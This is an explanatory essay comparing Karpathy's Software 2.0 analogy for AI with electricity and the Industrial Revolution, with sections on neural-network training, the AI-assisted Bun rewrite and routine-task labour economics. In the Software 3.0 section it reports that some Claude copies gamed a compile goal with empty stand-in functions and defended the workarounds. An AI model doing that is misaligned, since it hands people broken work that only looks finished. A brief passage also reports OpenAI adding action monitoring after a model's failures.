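# AI as a new kind of software: the Software 2.0 analogy compared with electricity and the Industrial Revolution

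## What does each comparison say about AI?

The Software 2.0 analogy is the idea that artificial intelligence (AI) is a new way of making computer programs, and that the arrival of computing is therefore the best guide to how AI will affect work and the economy. In *Verifiability*, a November 2025 blog post, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy preferred this analogy to the more familiar comparisons with electricity and the Industrial Revolution. His reason was that AI and computing are both "fundamentally about the automation of digital information processing". A payroll program and a chatbot both take in data and return data, whereas steam engines and electric motors move things.

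Karpathy uses that likeness to make a forecast about jobs. He argues that someone in the 1980s who wanted to predict which work computers would take over should have looked at specifiability, meaning how far people can write a task down as explicit rules. Typing, bookkeeping and arithmetic by hand were highly specifiable because a programmer could spell out every step. Karpathy calls such hand-written programs Software 1.0. In Software 2.0, developers set a goal and an optimiser searches for a neural network, a program made of numerical weights, that meets it. The feature to look at now is verifiability, meaning how far a system can attempt a task many times, efficiently, with an automatic score for each attempt. Karpathy therefore expects AI to improve quickly at mathematics and coding, possibly surpassing the best human experts, and more slowly at creative and strategic work and at tasks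 that combine real-world knowledge, context and common sense.

Karpathy was a founding member of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and later directed AI at the carmaker Tesla, where he led the computer-vision team for its Autopilot driving system. After leaving Tesla in 2022, he became one of the field's best-known teachers and coined the term "vibe coding" for building software by describing it to an AI. On 19 May 2026 he announced that he was joining Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to Axios' *OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy joins Anthropic* (2026). He works there on pre-training, the stage that gives a model its core knowledge, and is helping to start a team that uses Claude to speed up that research. He wrote the blog post half a year before the move. His career making such programs may help explain why he sees AI as software, but his argument should be judged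 on its merits.

### The two rivals

Andrew Ng, a co-founder of the online-course company Coursera, popularised the line "AI is the new electricity". Synced's *Artificial Intelligence is the New Electricity* (2017) dates his Stanford talk about it to 25 January 2017, when he was chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu. In Stanford's write-up, Lynch (2017) quotes Ng as finding it hard to name an industry that AI would not transform "in the next several years", just as electricity had transformed almost everything a century earlier. Ding and Dafoe's *Engines of Power* (2021) points to an earlier version by Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, who wrote in 2014: "Everything that we formerly electrified we will now cognitize." By January 2020, Ding and Dafoe found about 37,000 web pages with Ng's exact phrase. Ng kept using the phrase, and the abstract of a later talk, on MIT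 CSAIL's page *Andrew Ng*, describes AI as "beginning to transform every major industry".

Ng's electricity comparison was about how widely AI would be used, and he said little about growth rates. He thought shortages of data and of people who could fit AI to a particular business held back adoption in 2017. He also expected AI software to compete directly with many people for their jobs, and wanted government to pay the unemployed to study.

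Demis Hassabis, the Nobel laureate who runs Google DeepMind, is the best-known person to compare AI to the Industrial Revolution. *AI Will Be '10 Times Bigger Than the Industrial Revolution'* (Crouse, 2025) takes its title from an interview he gave to *The Guardian*. In his essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* (14 July 2026), Hassabis expects an impact of "perhaps 10x of the Industrial Revolution at 10x the speed". In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published, he calculated that the change would be "a hundred X" because it would take a decade instead of a century, and said even that was probably too low.

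This claim is harder to test than it sounds because Hassabis does not say what he means by ten times the impact, and in the same conversation he was impatient with economists who ask where AI shows up in gross domestic product (GDP). His claim is also about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the brain and thinks is a few years off. He also mixes the comparisons. In the paragraph before the one on the Industrial Revolution, he likens AGI to the discovery of electricity or fire, and rejects the internet and mobile phones, both products of computing, as too small.

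Others look further back: Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, compare AI with written language and the printing press.

Economic historians tend to treat steam, electricity and computing as similar kinds of technology. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, counts three industrial revolutions, one for each, and thinks AI may well bring a fourth. If so, the dispute is over which of the three AI most resembles.

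### The economic terms

All three were general-purpose technologies. Jovanovic and Rousseau take the usual definition from a 1995 paper by the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg. Under that definition, the technology must spread to most sectors, keep improving and so get cheaper to use, and prompt further inventions. Spread alone is not enough. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the screw, which is used in nearly every industry but only fastens things, whereas a computer stores records, does sums and plays films.

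The third condition explains much of the delay that historians find. A general-purpose technology produces its full benefit only when other equipment and habits change to suit it, as when factories gave each machine its own electric motor. A technology can therefore spread through firms and households long before it produces any measurable gain.

Calling AI a general-purpose technology does not settle how much growth to expect. Economists looking at much the same history disagreed about information technology. Robert Gordon held that it did not measure up to electricity. Jovanovic and Rousseau concluded that the electricity and information technology eras were similar, and expected the first half of the twenty-first century to grow faster than the 1950s and 1960s.

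A job is a bundle of tasks. The difference matters, though Karpathy writes "task/job" as if it did not. A bookkeeper adds up columns, but also chases late payers and explains the accounts to the business's owner. Software that does the adding may end the job, or may give the bookkeeper more time for the other tasks and for more clients. Specifiability and verifiability are features of tasks, so any forecast about a job must also account for what happens to the job's other tasks.

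Two measures of productivity come up in every argument about growth. Labour productivity is output per hour worked. Total factor productivity is a residual, the output growth left over after counting the growth of labour and capital. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Office of Productivity and Technology* handbook connects them as follows:

$$g_{\text{output per hour}} \approx g_{\text{TFP}} + \omega_K \, g_{\text{capital per hour}} + \omega_L \, g_{\text{labour composition}}$$

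Each *g* is a growth rate, TFP is total factor productivity, and labour composition is the skills and experience of the workforce. The weights ω are the shares of output's value that go to capital and to labour. Suppose capital's share is 0.4, capital per hour grows by 3% in a year, skills stay the same and TFP grows by 1%. Output per hour then grows by 1 + 0.4 × 3 = 2.2%, and more than half of that comes from extra equipment. A boom in building data centres could therefore raise labour productivity before AI had made the average office any more efficient. TFP growth is an imperfect measure too, because it also includes gains from better management and economies of scale.

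Labour's weight in that formula is closely related to the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. In the 1960s the economist Nicholas Kaldor observed that this share had been fairly stable, but it can change. In the models of Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, which Kishtainy summarises, the share falls when machines take over existing tasks and rises when new tasks are created for people. If the first effect is stronger than the second, output per hour can rise for a long time while pay lags behind.

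### When a precedent supports a forecast

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* distinguishes using an analogy to suggest ideas from using it to justify a conclusion. Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* similarly distinguishes conceptual from predictive analogies. "AI is the new electricity" works as a prompt for a businessman wondering where to look, but that doesn't show that it justifies a prediction.

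The dissertation *Analogical Reasoning and Plausibility in the Sciences* starts from the philosopher Mary Hesse's test for analogies. An analogy passes only if the features the two cases share are causally linked to the predicted outcome in the known case, and there is no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of link holds in the new case.

Power stations and AI data centres both serve distant customers over a network and charge by use. We might learn something about AI pricing from this similarity, but not about how long AI will take to raise productivity. Electrification was slow because factories had to be redesigned, not because of the network. A forecast that AI will also take decades therefore needs evidence that firms must reorganise to a similar extent before they benefit. Ng's remark that AI had to be customised for each business is some evidence of this, though it describes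 the AI of 2017.

Karpathy does explain why computers took over rote work. Programmers had to write the rules, and they could write rules only for rote work. AI removes that constraint, so the list of jobs that computers changed does not carry over. The more abstract principle that does carry over is that a technology for making programs automates whatever tasks its method can handle. That seems right but is nearly a truism, so the argument depends mainly on the claim that automatic scoring is what limits the new method. If training on scored tasks also makes models much better at tasks nobody can score, verifiability will be a far weaker predictor of what AI automates than specifiability was for earlier software. Karpathy allows for such generalisation but puts little trust in it ("fingers crossed").

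The comparison with the Industrial Revolution also has a causal version, though Hassabis's slogan leaves it out. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, transcribed in CEOInterviews' *Dwarkesh Patel on economic growth*, argues that growth has had a ceiling because the human population increases slowly. AI, he says, would make capital and labour "functionally equivalent" because data centres and robot factories could do the work of people and build more robot factories. Once this cycle could sustain itself, Patel would expect "20% growth plus". His argument depends on whether it can do so when so much work is physical. Kishtainy gives poaching eggs, cutting hair and soothing toddlers as examples of what AI would still have to learn.

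### The predictions

The table lists what should happen if each comparison holds. A prediction is labelled "stated" if a proponent has made it, and "inferred" if it follows from the precedent, whether or not any proponent would agree with it.

| Comparison | Which work goes first | How fast | Effect on growth | Effect on workers | Who owns and regulates it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing (Software 2.0) | Stated by Karpathy: tasks with automatic scoring, such as mathematics and code | Inferred: quickly, since AI runs on computers and networks already in place; slower where results are hard to check | Stated by Karpathy: growth stays near 2% a year | Inferred: people with checkable tasks lose them first; those who do the rest may gain | Inferred: private firms license it as software, under light rules |
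| Electricity | Stated by Ng: no single trade; every industry changes | Stated by Ng: several years. Inferred from history: decades | Inferred: little at first, then a broad rise in productivity growth once firms reorganise | Stated by Ng: many face competition from software and need retraining | Inferred: a few large suppliers sell a metered service, and governments regulate them as utilities |
| Industrial Revolution | Inferred: whatever machines do most cheaply, skilled trades included, and eventually most labour | Stated by Hassabis: a decade instead of a century | Stated by Hassabis: ten times the original impact. Stated by Patel: 20% a year or more | Inferred: output rises well before wages do. Stated by Hassabis: abundance, which will need a new economic system | Inferred: owners of the machines take the early gains, and regulation comes late |

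Karpathy's growth figure comes from a long interview with Patel in October 2025, where the chapter on the subject is titled "AGI will blend into 2% GDP growth". Patel's own figure is ten times higher, and this gap is the widest in the table and the easiest to check against national accounts. Several years of 20% growth would refute the 2% forecast, but ordinary growth in 2026 would be only weak evidence against Patel's, because his prediction is about a kind of AI that Hassabis says does not exist yet.

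The electricity row also contains a conflict. Ng predicted transformation within several years, but the precedent he used took decades. Either his timeline or the comparison must be wrong about the pace, and by late 2026 enough time has passed to see which. The inferred entry on wages has firmer historical support. Kishtainy cites the economic historian Robert Allen, who found that British real wages stagnated in the early decades of the Industrial Revolution even as output per worker rose, and caught up only after the middle of the nineteenth century.

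A comparison can also hold in one column and fail in another. Karpathy could be right about which tasks are automated first but wrong about growth, and AI could spread like software yet be regulated like a utility.

The last column is the most speculative, because the people who use these comparisons seldom base their views on regulation on them. Hassabis wants an industry-funded standards body under US government oversight, modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices Wall Street firms. Developers of the most advanced models would at first submit them voluntarily, up to 30 days before release, and would later have to pass the body's tests to sell in the American market. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would rather have an agency like the Federal Aviation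 Administration with the power to block unsafe models.

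## In what sense is a trained neural network software?

Karpathy's preference for computing as the precedent grew out of his earlier idea that training a neural network is a way of writing a program. He set this out in a 2017 essay, *Software 2.0*, when he was running AI at Tesla. He thought neural networks were the start of "a fundamental shift in how we develop software", while many engineers at the time saw them as just another statistical tool for sorting things into categories.

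### Training as a search

His argument begins with the set of all possible programs, which he calls program space. A programmer who writes code by hand picks out a single point in that space. Someone who trains a network instead states a goal, such as matching a set of example answers or winning at Go, and writes a rough skeleton of the program. This skeleton is the network's architecture, which specifies how many layers of arithmetic the network has and how they connect, but leaves the numbers inside (the weights) blank. Each way of filling in the weights gives a different program, so the architecture defines a region of program space. A computer then searches that region for a program that meets the goal.

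The search is feasible because the region is continuous. Changing a weight by a thousandth changes the network's behaviour only slightly, whereas changing one character of ordinary code often breaks it, and the computer can measure whether the change to the weight helped. A method called backpropagation calculates, for all the weights at once, how much a small change to each would raise or lower the error. Gradient descent then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and the two steps repeat many times. In practice the computer estimates the error from a small random batch of examples at each step, which is why engineers call the method "stochastic" gradient descent.

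Karpathy then compares training a network to compiling a program. In Software 1.0, a compiler turns human-readable source code into a binary that the machine can run. In Software 2.0, the dataset and the architecture are the source code, training is the compilation, and the finished weights are the binary. Hardly anyone edits binaries or weights by hand. If a network gets a rare case wrong, its developers add more labelled examples of that case and train it again. Karpathy therefore expected programming teams to split, with most people expanding and cleaning datasets while a few conventional programmers maintained the training code and related tools.

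### A program with one weight

Suppose we want a program that doubles a number. The dataset has two pairs of inputs and correct outputs, (1, 2) and (2, 4). The architecture is "multiply the input by *w*", so the single weight *w* is all there is to find. The goal is to make the mean squared error, the average of the squared gaps between the program's outputs and the correct ones, as small as possible:

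$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(w-2)^2 + (2w-4)^2\right] = \tfrac{5}{2}(w-2)^2$$

The slope of this error is 5(*w* − 2). Gradient descent subtracts the slope times a step size, here 0.1:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - 0.1 \times 5(w-2) = w - 0.5(w-2)$$

Each step therefore halves the distance between the weight and 2. Starting from 0, the weight goes to 1, 1.5, 1.75 and 1.875, and after ten steps it is about 1.998. The error falls from 10 to 2.5 to 0.625 and continues towards zero. The weight gets close to 2 without anyone typing in the rule "multiply by 2".

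People still chose the step size, the training data and the architecture, and each choice mattered. With a step size of 0.5, the weight would have overshot, going from 0 to 5 to −2.5 and then further and further away. If someone had mistyped the second pair as (2, 6), training would have settled on 2.8, and fixing that bug would have meant correcting the data. No value of *w* could make this architecture compute "double it and add one", because the program returns 0 whenever the input is 0.

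Training is a poor way to double a number. A programmer can write "return 2 * x" in a few seconds and get exact answers for every input, rather than the trained version's approximations.

A photograph of a face might reach the computer as a million brightness values, and nearly all of them change when the person turns their head or someone switches on a lamp. A rule such as "two dark patches above a lighter one" would match plug sockets and miss people with their eyes shut. We recognise faces without knowing how we do it, so we have no rule to give a programmer, but we can easily say who is in a photograph. Karpathy's central claim in the essay is that for many real problems, collecting examples of the right behaviour is much easier than writing the program. The procedure for faces is the same as for doubling, but it produces millions of weights that nobody can interpret, rather than one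 that anyone can.

### The benefits and the forecasts

Most of the benefits Karpathy listed are practical ones for engineers. A typical network in 2017 repeated two simple operations, multiplying matrices and replacing negative numbers with zero. This makes it easier to guarantee that the operations are correct, to design chips for them and to move the network between kinds of machine. Every run uses the same amount of arithmetic and memory, so the program cannot get stuck in an endless loop. Developers who need more speed can shrink the network and retrain it, though it loses some accuracy. They can also join two separately trained networks and train them further as one, so that each adapts to the other. Karpathy listed the main benefit last, saying that a network was better than any code a person could write for images, video, sound and speech.

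The point about running time is less true now than when it was made. It still holds for one pass through a network, but a language model makes a pass for every word fragment it produces, and nobody knows in advance how many the answer to a hard question will need.

He also acknowledged drawbacks. Developers would often have to choose between a 90% accurate model they understood and a 99% accurate one they did not. Networks could "silently fail", for instance by absorbing biases from datasets too large for anyone to inspect. They were also vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs altered, often imperceptibly, so that the network gets them wrong.

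The specific cases held up well as forecasts. Speech recognition had already switched to neural networks by 2017, machine translation was following, and neither went back. DeepMind's network AlphaGo Zero was by then the strongest Go player in the world, and Karpathy expected similar results in the video games Dota 2 and StarCraft. Both results came in 2019. In his 2025 talk *Software Is Changing (Again)*, Karpathy recalled that his team's Autopilot software at Tesla had begun with a lot of hand-written C++ and some networks for recognising images. As the networks improved, they took over other jobs, such as combining the views from several cameras over time, and the team deleted the C++ that had done them.

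His broader slogan, that Software 2.0 "is eating software", held up much less well. In *Karpathy*, a reply to that talk, Marton Trencseni (2025) pointed out that the Linux kernel, the Chrome browser, Microsoft Word and big-budget games all still ran on hand-written logic. Trencseni, who manages a data science team, found that most companies lacked the large, specialised datasets they would need to train their own networks. His favourite evidence was that he had never seen an app rearrange its own interface using the vast records software firms have of which buttons people press.

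One of Trencseni's examples partly supports Karpathy, though. Trencseni says his team solves most of its problems with older methods such as random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. Random forests are not neural networks, but they also learn their rules from data. The idea of finding a program by training spread more widely than neural networks themselves, which did not reach every area of software.

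Karpathy had also made a more careful forecast near the end of the essay. He expected Software 2.0 to spread where two conditions both held: people could test a program easily and repeatedly, and the algorithm was hard to design by hand. An operating system's kernel fails the second condition because engineers know how to write one. In the discussion of the talk on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, Trencseni found a veteran engineer giving almost the same rule, that networks work better when nobody can write a formal specification and data is plentiful. Karpathy joined that discussion to explain that his version numbers were categories, not a ranking. This position is sensible, but it is more modest than predicting a massive migration of old code into new.

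### Who does the work?

In *Data ex machina*, a response from December 2017, Vicki Boykis objected instead that Karpathy had left out human judgement. She divided making a network into six steps: collecting data, cleaning it, selecting features (the measurements the network will use), designing the network, training it and evaluating the result. She thought the computer could take over only the design and the training, and that the other steps required custom code and human judgement.

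This is a little unfair to him, since he had said that curating data would become most of the job. The description fits projects that depend on labelled examples, but it fits less well when the goal is a score. Boykis quotes an early wording of the essay whose only example of a goal is a dataset of inputs and outputs, while the current version adds winning a game of Go. A system that learns Go by playing against itself needs no one to collect or clean data, because the rules of the game determine who won.

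Boykis's other doubt has held up better. She argued that people understand software best when they can see how it was written and change it, and asked what happens when nobody can tell why a network fails to recognise a red light. Karpathy's remedy, more labelled pictures of red lights, may well fix the fault without explaining why it occurred.

### Networks that write ordinary code

In 2017, Karpathy expected trained networks to replace hand-written code, but he did not foresee that they would become very good at writing code themselves. By July 2025, Trencseni, who calls AI-assisted coding "Software 1.5", thought it was the real threat to the old way of programming, and expected AI systems to help write practically every line of code that technology firms produced.

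A year later, Jarred Sumner (2026) described a much larger change in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Bun is a popular toolkit for running and packaging JavaScript programs. Sumner had built it in Zig, a programming language in which programmers must release memory themselves, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. The compiler for Rust, another language, rejects many such mistakes before the program runs. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code would need about a year to translate Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig, and could improve nothing else during that time, so he would never have attempted it by hand. In May 2026 he did it in 11 days with an unreleased version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

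Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude which Rust patterns should replace which Zig ones, and Claude turned the conversation into a written guide. After a trial on three files, he set it to work on all 1,448. At the peak, about 64 copies of Claude were running. One copy translated a file, two others looked for reasons the translation was wrong, and another made the corrections. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the first full draft took about two days, and by Sumner's account none of it ran. The compiler then reported about 16,000 errors, which the copies of Claude divided up and worked through.

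The Rust version then had to pass Bun's own tests, which make more than a million individual checks. The tests are written in a third language, TypeScript, so they could check the Rust version just as they had checked the Zig one. Within two days the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23, and Sumner adopted the new code once every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. The team later found 19 things that the rewrite had broken, and fixed them all.

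Sumner has a stake in the project, since Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him, and the year of work he says he avoided is his own guess. It is easier to confirm that the new version works. The developer Simon Willison (2026) searched the copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, on his own computer and found the names of 563 Rust source files from Bun inside it, so the new version was already running on a very large number of machines. However, the task suited the method unusually well because the old program and its million checks already defined what Bun should do, and a team starting a new product has no existing program or checks to work from.

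Before Anthropic launched Claude Code in February 2025, Claude's share of the code going into the company's products was in the low single digits, according to The Decoder. By the second quarter of 2026 it was more than 80%, and the average engineer was shipping eight times as much code a day as in 2024. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) of 26 October, the document that a company files before selling shares to the public, gave the share as 90%, and LeMagIT used that figure in the headline of *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). The rise from 80% to 90% may be partly a matter of definition, since Anthropic's managers had already put the figure above 90% when they included scripts and experiments. Lines of code are also a poor measure of useful work, and The Decoder cautioned that the true gain in productivity was unclear. Other developers are also using AI more, though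 not as much as Anthropic. Anthropic found that the proportion of projects on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, with signs of AI coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

The result is Software 1.0. The new Bun consists of explicit instructions that a person can read, and it runs without any neural network. This weakens one of Karpathy's original reasons for expecting networks to replace code, which was that collecting examples is often easier than writing a program. Where a rule exists, a developer can now ask a model to write it down once, then run the resulting code millions of times, with almost no computation per run and the same answer every time. Training a special network for the job, or asking a language model every time, would make no sense.

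People also want more code when it gets cheaper. Willison (2026) quotes Karpathy, the best-known advocate of Software 2.0, who reacted to Claude Fable 5 in June by saying that he felt his own demand for software "growing substantially". He was using a neural network to get more Software 1.0, such as dashboards, single-use apps and test suites ten times the size. He attributed the growth in demand to Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of a thing when it gets cheaper that total consumption rises.

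### Software 3.0

The networks that Karpathy described in 2017 each did one job. A network trained to sort photographs could not translate French. Large language models can do a wide range of tasks because the text they learn from contains examples of them, and a user chooses a task by describing it. In the 2025 talk Karpathy called this Software 3.0, in which the prompt is a program written in English.

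His example was deciding whether a text expresses a positive or negative opinion. The last row of the table shows this task for film reviews.

| | Software 1.0 | Software 2.0 | Software 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people supply | Explicit rules | A goal, data or a reward, and an architecture | Instructions and background in ordinary language |
| What carries it out | A processor, following the rules | A network whose weights an optimiser has set | A trained language model, responding to the instructions |
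| How to correct a mistake | Edit the faulty line | Add or correct examples and retrain | Reword the instructions or supply more background |
| Sorting film reviews | A Python script that counts words such as "dull" | A network trained on thousands of labelled reviews | A request with three or four sample reviews and answers |

Karpathy developed the idea in a talk at an event on 20 April 2026 (Sequoia Capital, *AI Ascent 2026*, 2026). He published a summary and a tidied transcript of the talk on his blog (Karpathy, *Sequoia Ascent 2026 summary*, 2026). An AI system produced both, and he read them over and found no glaring errors. In this account, the model is an interpreter, a program that carries out instructions as it reads them. Its context window, the text and images it can take in at once, holds the instructions.

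One example is the installation of OpenClaw, an AI agent. Developers normally write an installation script with separate branches for each kind of computer, and such scripts grow long and break easily. OpenClaw's developers instead provided a block of text for the user to paste into an AI agent. The agent looks at the machine, carries out the steps and deals with errors as they come up. The summary calls this kind of program "less precise, but more adaptive", which seems fair.

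Another example is MenuGen, an app Karpathy built to show pictures of the dishes on a restaurant menu. In the 2025 talk he said that AI-written code gave him a working demo in a few hours, but adding logins, payments and a web address took another week of clicking through settings pages. He later saw someone give Google's Gemini a photograph of a menu and have it draw the dishes onto the picture, and concluded that his app "shouldn't exist". He is right about the step from photograph to pictures, but ordinary software still handles the logins and payments, now through Google's own account and billing systems.

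People debug Software 3.0 by rewording it. During the Bun project, Sumner told the copies of Claude to get every part of the code to compile, and some of them did so by replacing troublesome functions with empty stand-ins that compiled but did nothing useful. They also began to leave long comments justifying their workarounds. Sumner added a few lines of English telling the reviewing copies to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The problem stopped within hours, though he had not changed any weights or edited the Rust code himself.

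Neither Software 2.0 nor Software 3.0 has replaced the kinds that came before it. The model that interprets a Software 3.0 prompt is a product of Software 2.0, and it runs on computers full of Software 1.0. In 2025 Karpathy advised students to become fluent in all three and choose whichever suits the job. In 2026 he speculated about machines controlled by a neural network that would use conventional processors only for exact work, but he expected the shift to happen "piece by piece".

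### Is "program" the right word?

A trained neural network is software in the literal sense. It consists of a file of numbers and a fairly short piece of code that combines them with an input, and together they specify exactly what a computer should do. It is still software even though nobody chose the numbers by hand, just as a binary is still a program even though a compiler produced it.

The comparison between training and compiling is weaker. A compiler is supposed to produce a binary that behaves as the source code specifies for every possible input. A dataset specifies the output only for the examples in it. The pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) fit both "double the number" and "raise 2 to that power", but these rules give 6 and 8 when the input is 3. The one-weight program had to learn doubling because its architecture allowed no other rule that fit the pairs. A large network can represent many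 rules that agree on all its training data and differ elsewhere, and the data alone does not determine which one training will find.

Training sometimes gives a model useful strategies that nobody wrote down for it. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy on an example from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers trained language models this way on mathematics and code puzzles that a computer could mark. The models learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches.

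Hand-written programs also do things that nobody intended, but programmers can often trace these bugs to specific code. One of the 19 faults in the new Bun stopped web pages from updating properly while a developer was editing them. Sumner's team traced it to a single line. In Zig, one kind of check runs in every version of the program, but the Rust equivalent is left out of the version that goes to users, and a necessary instruction inside the check was left out with it. Finding the line fully explained the fault and made it easy to fix.

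A fault in a trained network usually can't be traced to a line of code, so developers rely heavily on testing, which can miss problems. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long tasks after the model failed in ways that existing tests had missed. Before restoring limited access, OpenAI built new tests from those failures and added monitoring of the model's whole sequence of actions.

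## Did computers take the work that could be written as rules?

Karpathy's forecast about AI rests on the claim that specifiability was the best guide to which work computers would take over from the 1980s. The economists Autor, Levy and Murnane tested a very similar idea in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), more than twenty years before his blog post. They called a task "routine" if a machine could do it by following explicit programmed rules, which is what Karpathy means by specifiable. The word is a little misleading, because driving to work feels routine to most people but counts as non-routine under this definition, since nobody could write down the rules for getting a car through city traffic.

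### The routine-task model

Autor and colleagues also separated manual tasks from cognitive ones, which gives four kinds of work.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line | Driving through city traffic |
| Cognitive | Keeping accounts, connecting telephone calls | Solving new problems, persuading people, managing staff |

They expected computers to replace people in routine work, both cognitive and manual, and to make people more productive at non-routine cognitive work. For example, a lawyer who can search case law quickly does better research. They expected little effect on non-routine manual work.

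Machines had been replacing repetitive manual labour since the Industrial Revolution, so what was new about computers was that they replaced routine cognitive work. Nineteenth-century technology had created a great deal of clerical work, because businesses had more information to record and only people could record it. Computers increased the amount of information processing again, but they could do it themselves.

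The model behind these expectations is short. It treats all output, *Q*, as the product of routine and non-routine work:

$$Q = (L_R + C)^{1-\beta} \, L_N^{\beta}$$

Here *L*<sub>R</sub> is routine labour, *L*<sub>N</sub> is non-routine labour, *C* is computer capital, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the importance of non-routine work. Computers and routine labour are added together, so a firm can swap one for the other. Non-routine labour multiplies the total, so each hour of it is worth more when more routine work is done.

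Suppose β is one half and the price of computing halves. Pay for a unit of routine work must also halve, because no firm will pay a person more than a computer that does the same work would cost. Firms then use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine labour, and pay for non-routine labour doubles. In response, some people move from routine to non-routine tasks. The economy ends up using far more routine input, but computers supply the whole increase and people do less routine work than before.

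In this model, the falling price of computing drives automation. A forecaster could tell which tasks were at risk by whether they could be written as rules, but the timing depended on the price. Office managers knew the rules for working out a payroll long before they could afford a machine to apply them. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi’s Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, cites an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the cost of a standard set of calculations has fallen at least 1.7 trillion-fold since people did them by hand, with most of the fall after 1980.

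### What the data showed

To test the model, Autor and colleagues needed data on what people did at work, rather than on their qualifications. They used the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US Department of Labor examiners visited workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 scales. The economists chose five of the scales, including mathematics as a proxy for analytic work and working to set limits, tolerances or standards as a proxy for routine cognitive work. They combined the ratings with census and survey data on who held which job between 1960 and 1998, and expressed each rating as a percentile of the 1960 workforce.

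One of their tests is close to a forecast, because it compares how much of each industry's work was routine in 1960, when hardly anyone used a computer, with the industry's computer use in 1997. An industry whose routine share was ten percentage points higher than another's typically came 19 places higher in a 100-place ranking of computer use. That supports the theory, but routine work accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in computer use among the 140 industries. Predictions made in 1960 from routine work alone would have been better than chance but often wrong.

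The mix of tasks also changed as the model predicted. Between 1970 and 1998, the average worker's score fell by 8.7 percentile points for routine cognitive tasks and 4.3 for routine manual tasks, although both had been rising in the 1960s. Scores rose by 6.8 points for analytic tasks and 11.5 for managing and dealing with people. The changes were largest in the industries that took up computers fastest. Those industries had not stood out in the 1960s, which makes it less likely that they were already changing for some other reason. Investment in computers predicted the shift, but investment in equipment as a whole explained little of it.

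Some of the change happened within existing occupations. In 1976, a government careers handbook described secretaries as people who mostly typed, took shorthand and dealt with callers. By 2000, the same handbook described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. The economists compared the 1977 and 1991 ratings of the same occupations and found that those that had computerised most had lost the most routine cognitive work. They found no such pattern for routine manual work.

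The headline estimate, that these changes explain 60% of the growth in demand for graduates from 1970 to 1998, deserves less trust. In a 2001 draft, Autor and colleagues had put the share at 30% to 40%. In the published version, the part linked to computers is only 20% to 25% when changes within occupations are excluded. The task ratings are also rough. For example, the rating for routine manual work measures finger dexterity, which surgeons also need. When the economists replaced their chosen ratings with broader composites, the link between computers and falling routine cognitive work was statistically significant only in the 1990s. However, they cite a study by Spitz that found the same pattern in German data with much more detail about tasks.

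### Knowing more than we can tell

Autor uses a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi to explain why programmers couldn't write rules for the rest. Polanyi wrote in 1966 that "we can know more than we can tell", which Autor calls Polanyi's paradox. Polanyi's example was driving, where no amount of schooling in the theory of the motor car could replace the driver's skill. Autor's own examples are tidying a cupboard and coming up with a hypothesis, and the paradox applies equally to recognising a face.

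The paradox limits hand-written programs, but engineers got round it without learning from examples by changing the task. Autor and colleagues credit the economist Herbert Simon with noticing in 1960 that a machine needs less flexibility if somebody controls its surroundings. For example, no programmer in the 1970s could have written rules for a cash machine to recognise a customer or judge a signature, so banks gave customers a card with a magnetic stripe for the machine to read. Specifiability is therefore harder to use as a predictor than Karpathy's version suggests, because a forecaster must also guess which tasks somebody will redesign until rules are enough.

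The other way to get around the paradox is to train a neural network, as in Software 2.0. In a 2003 footnote, Autor and colleagues said such networks had so far played little part in the computer revolution.

### The missing middle

Routine tasks were most common in jobs with middling pay, such as bookkeeping, clerical work and repetitive factory work. Well-paid professional work is mostly non-routine and cognitive, while cleaning and caring for people are poorly paid and mostly non-routine and manual. If computers take over routine tasks, employment should shrink in middle-paid jobs and grow in well-paid and poorly paid ones. Economists call this job polarisation, and Autor regards it as a consequence of Polanyi's paradox.

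Factories account for much of the loss. According to Bessen's *Toil and Technology* (2015), US manufacturing lost 5 million jobs over three decades and was the only major occupational group to shrink persistently. But factories are also where the effects of computers and foreign competition are hardest to separate. Autor lists other possible causes of the changes in jobs and pay, including weaker trade unions, a lower real minimum wage, tax changes and the supply of graduates. Some of these causes are linked to computing, since cheap communications made it easier to move production abroad. He doubts that anyone can isolate the "pure" effect of any one of them.

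The University of Chicago polled a panel of leading academic economists in February 2014. Of those who answered, 43% agreed that information technology and automation were a central reason median US wages had stagnated over the previous decade, 28% disagreed and 30% were uncertain. A much larger share, 88%, agreed that automation had not historically reduced employment in the United States.

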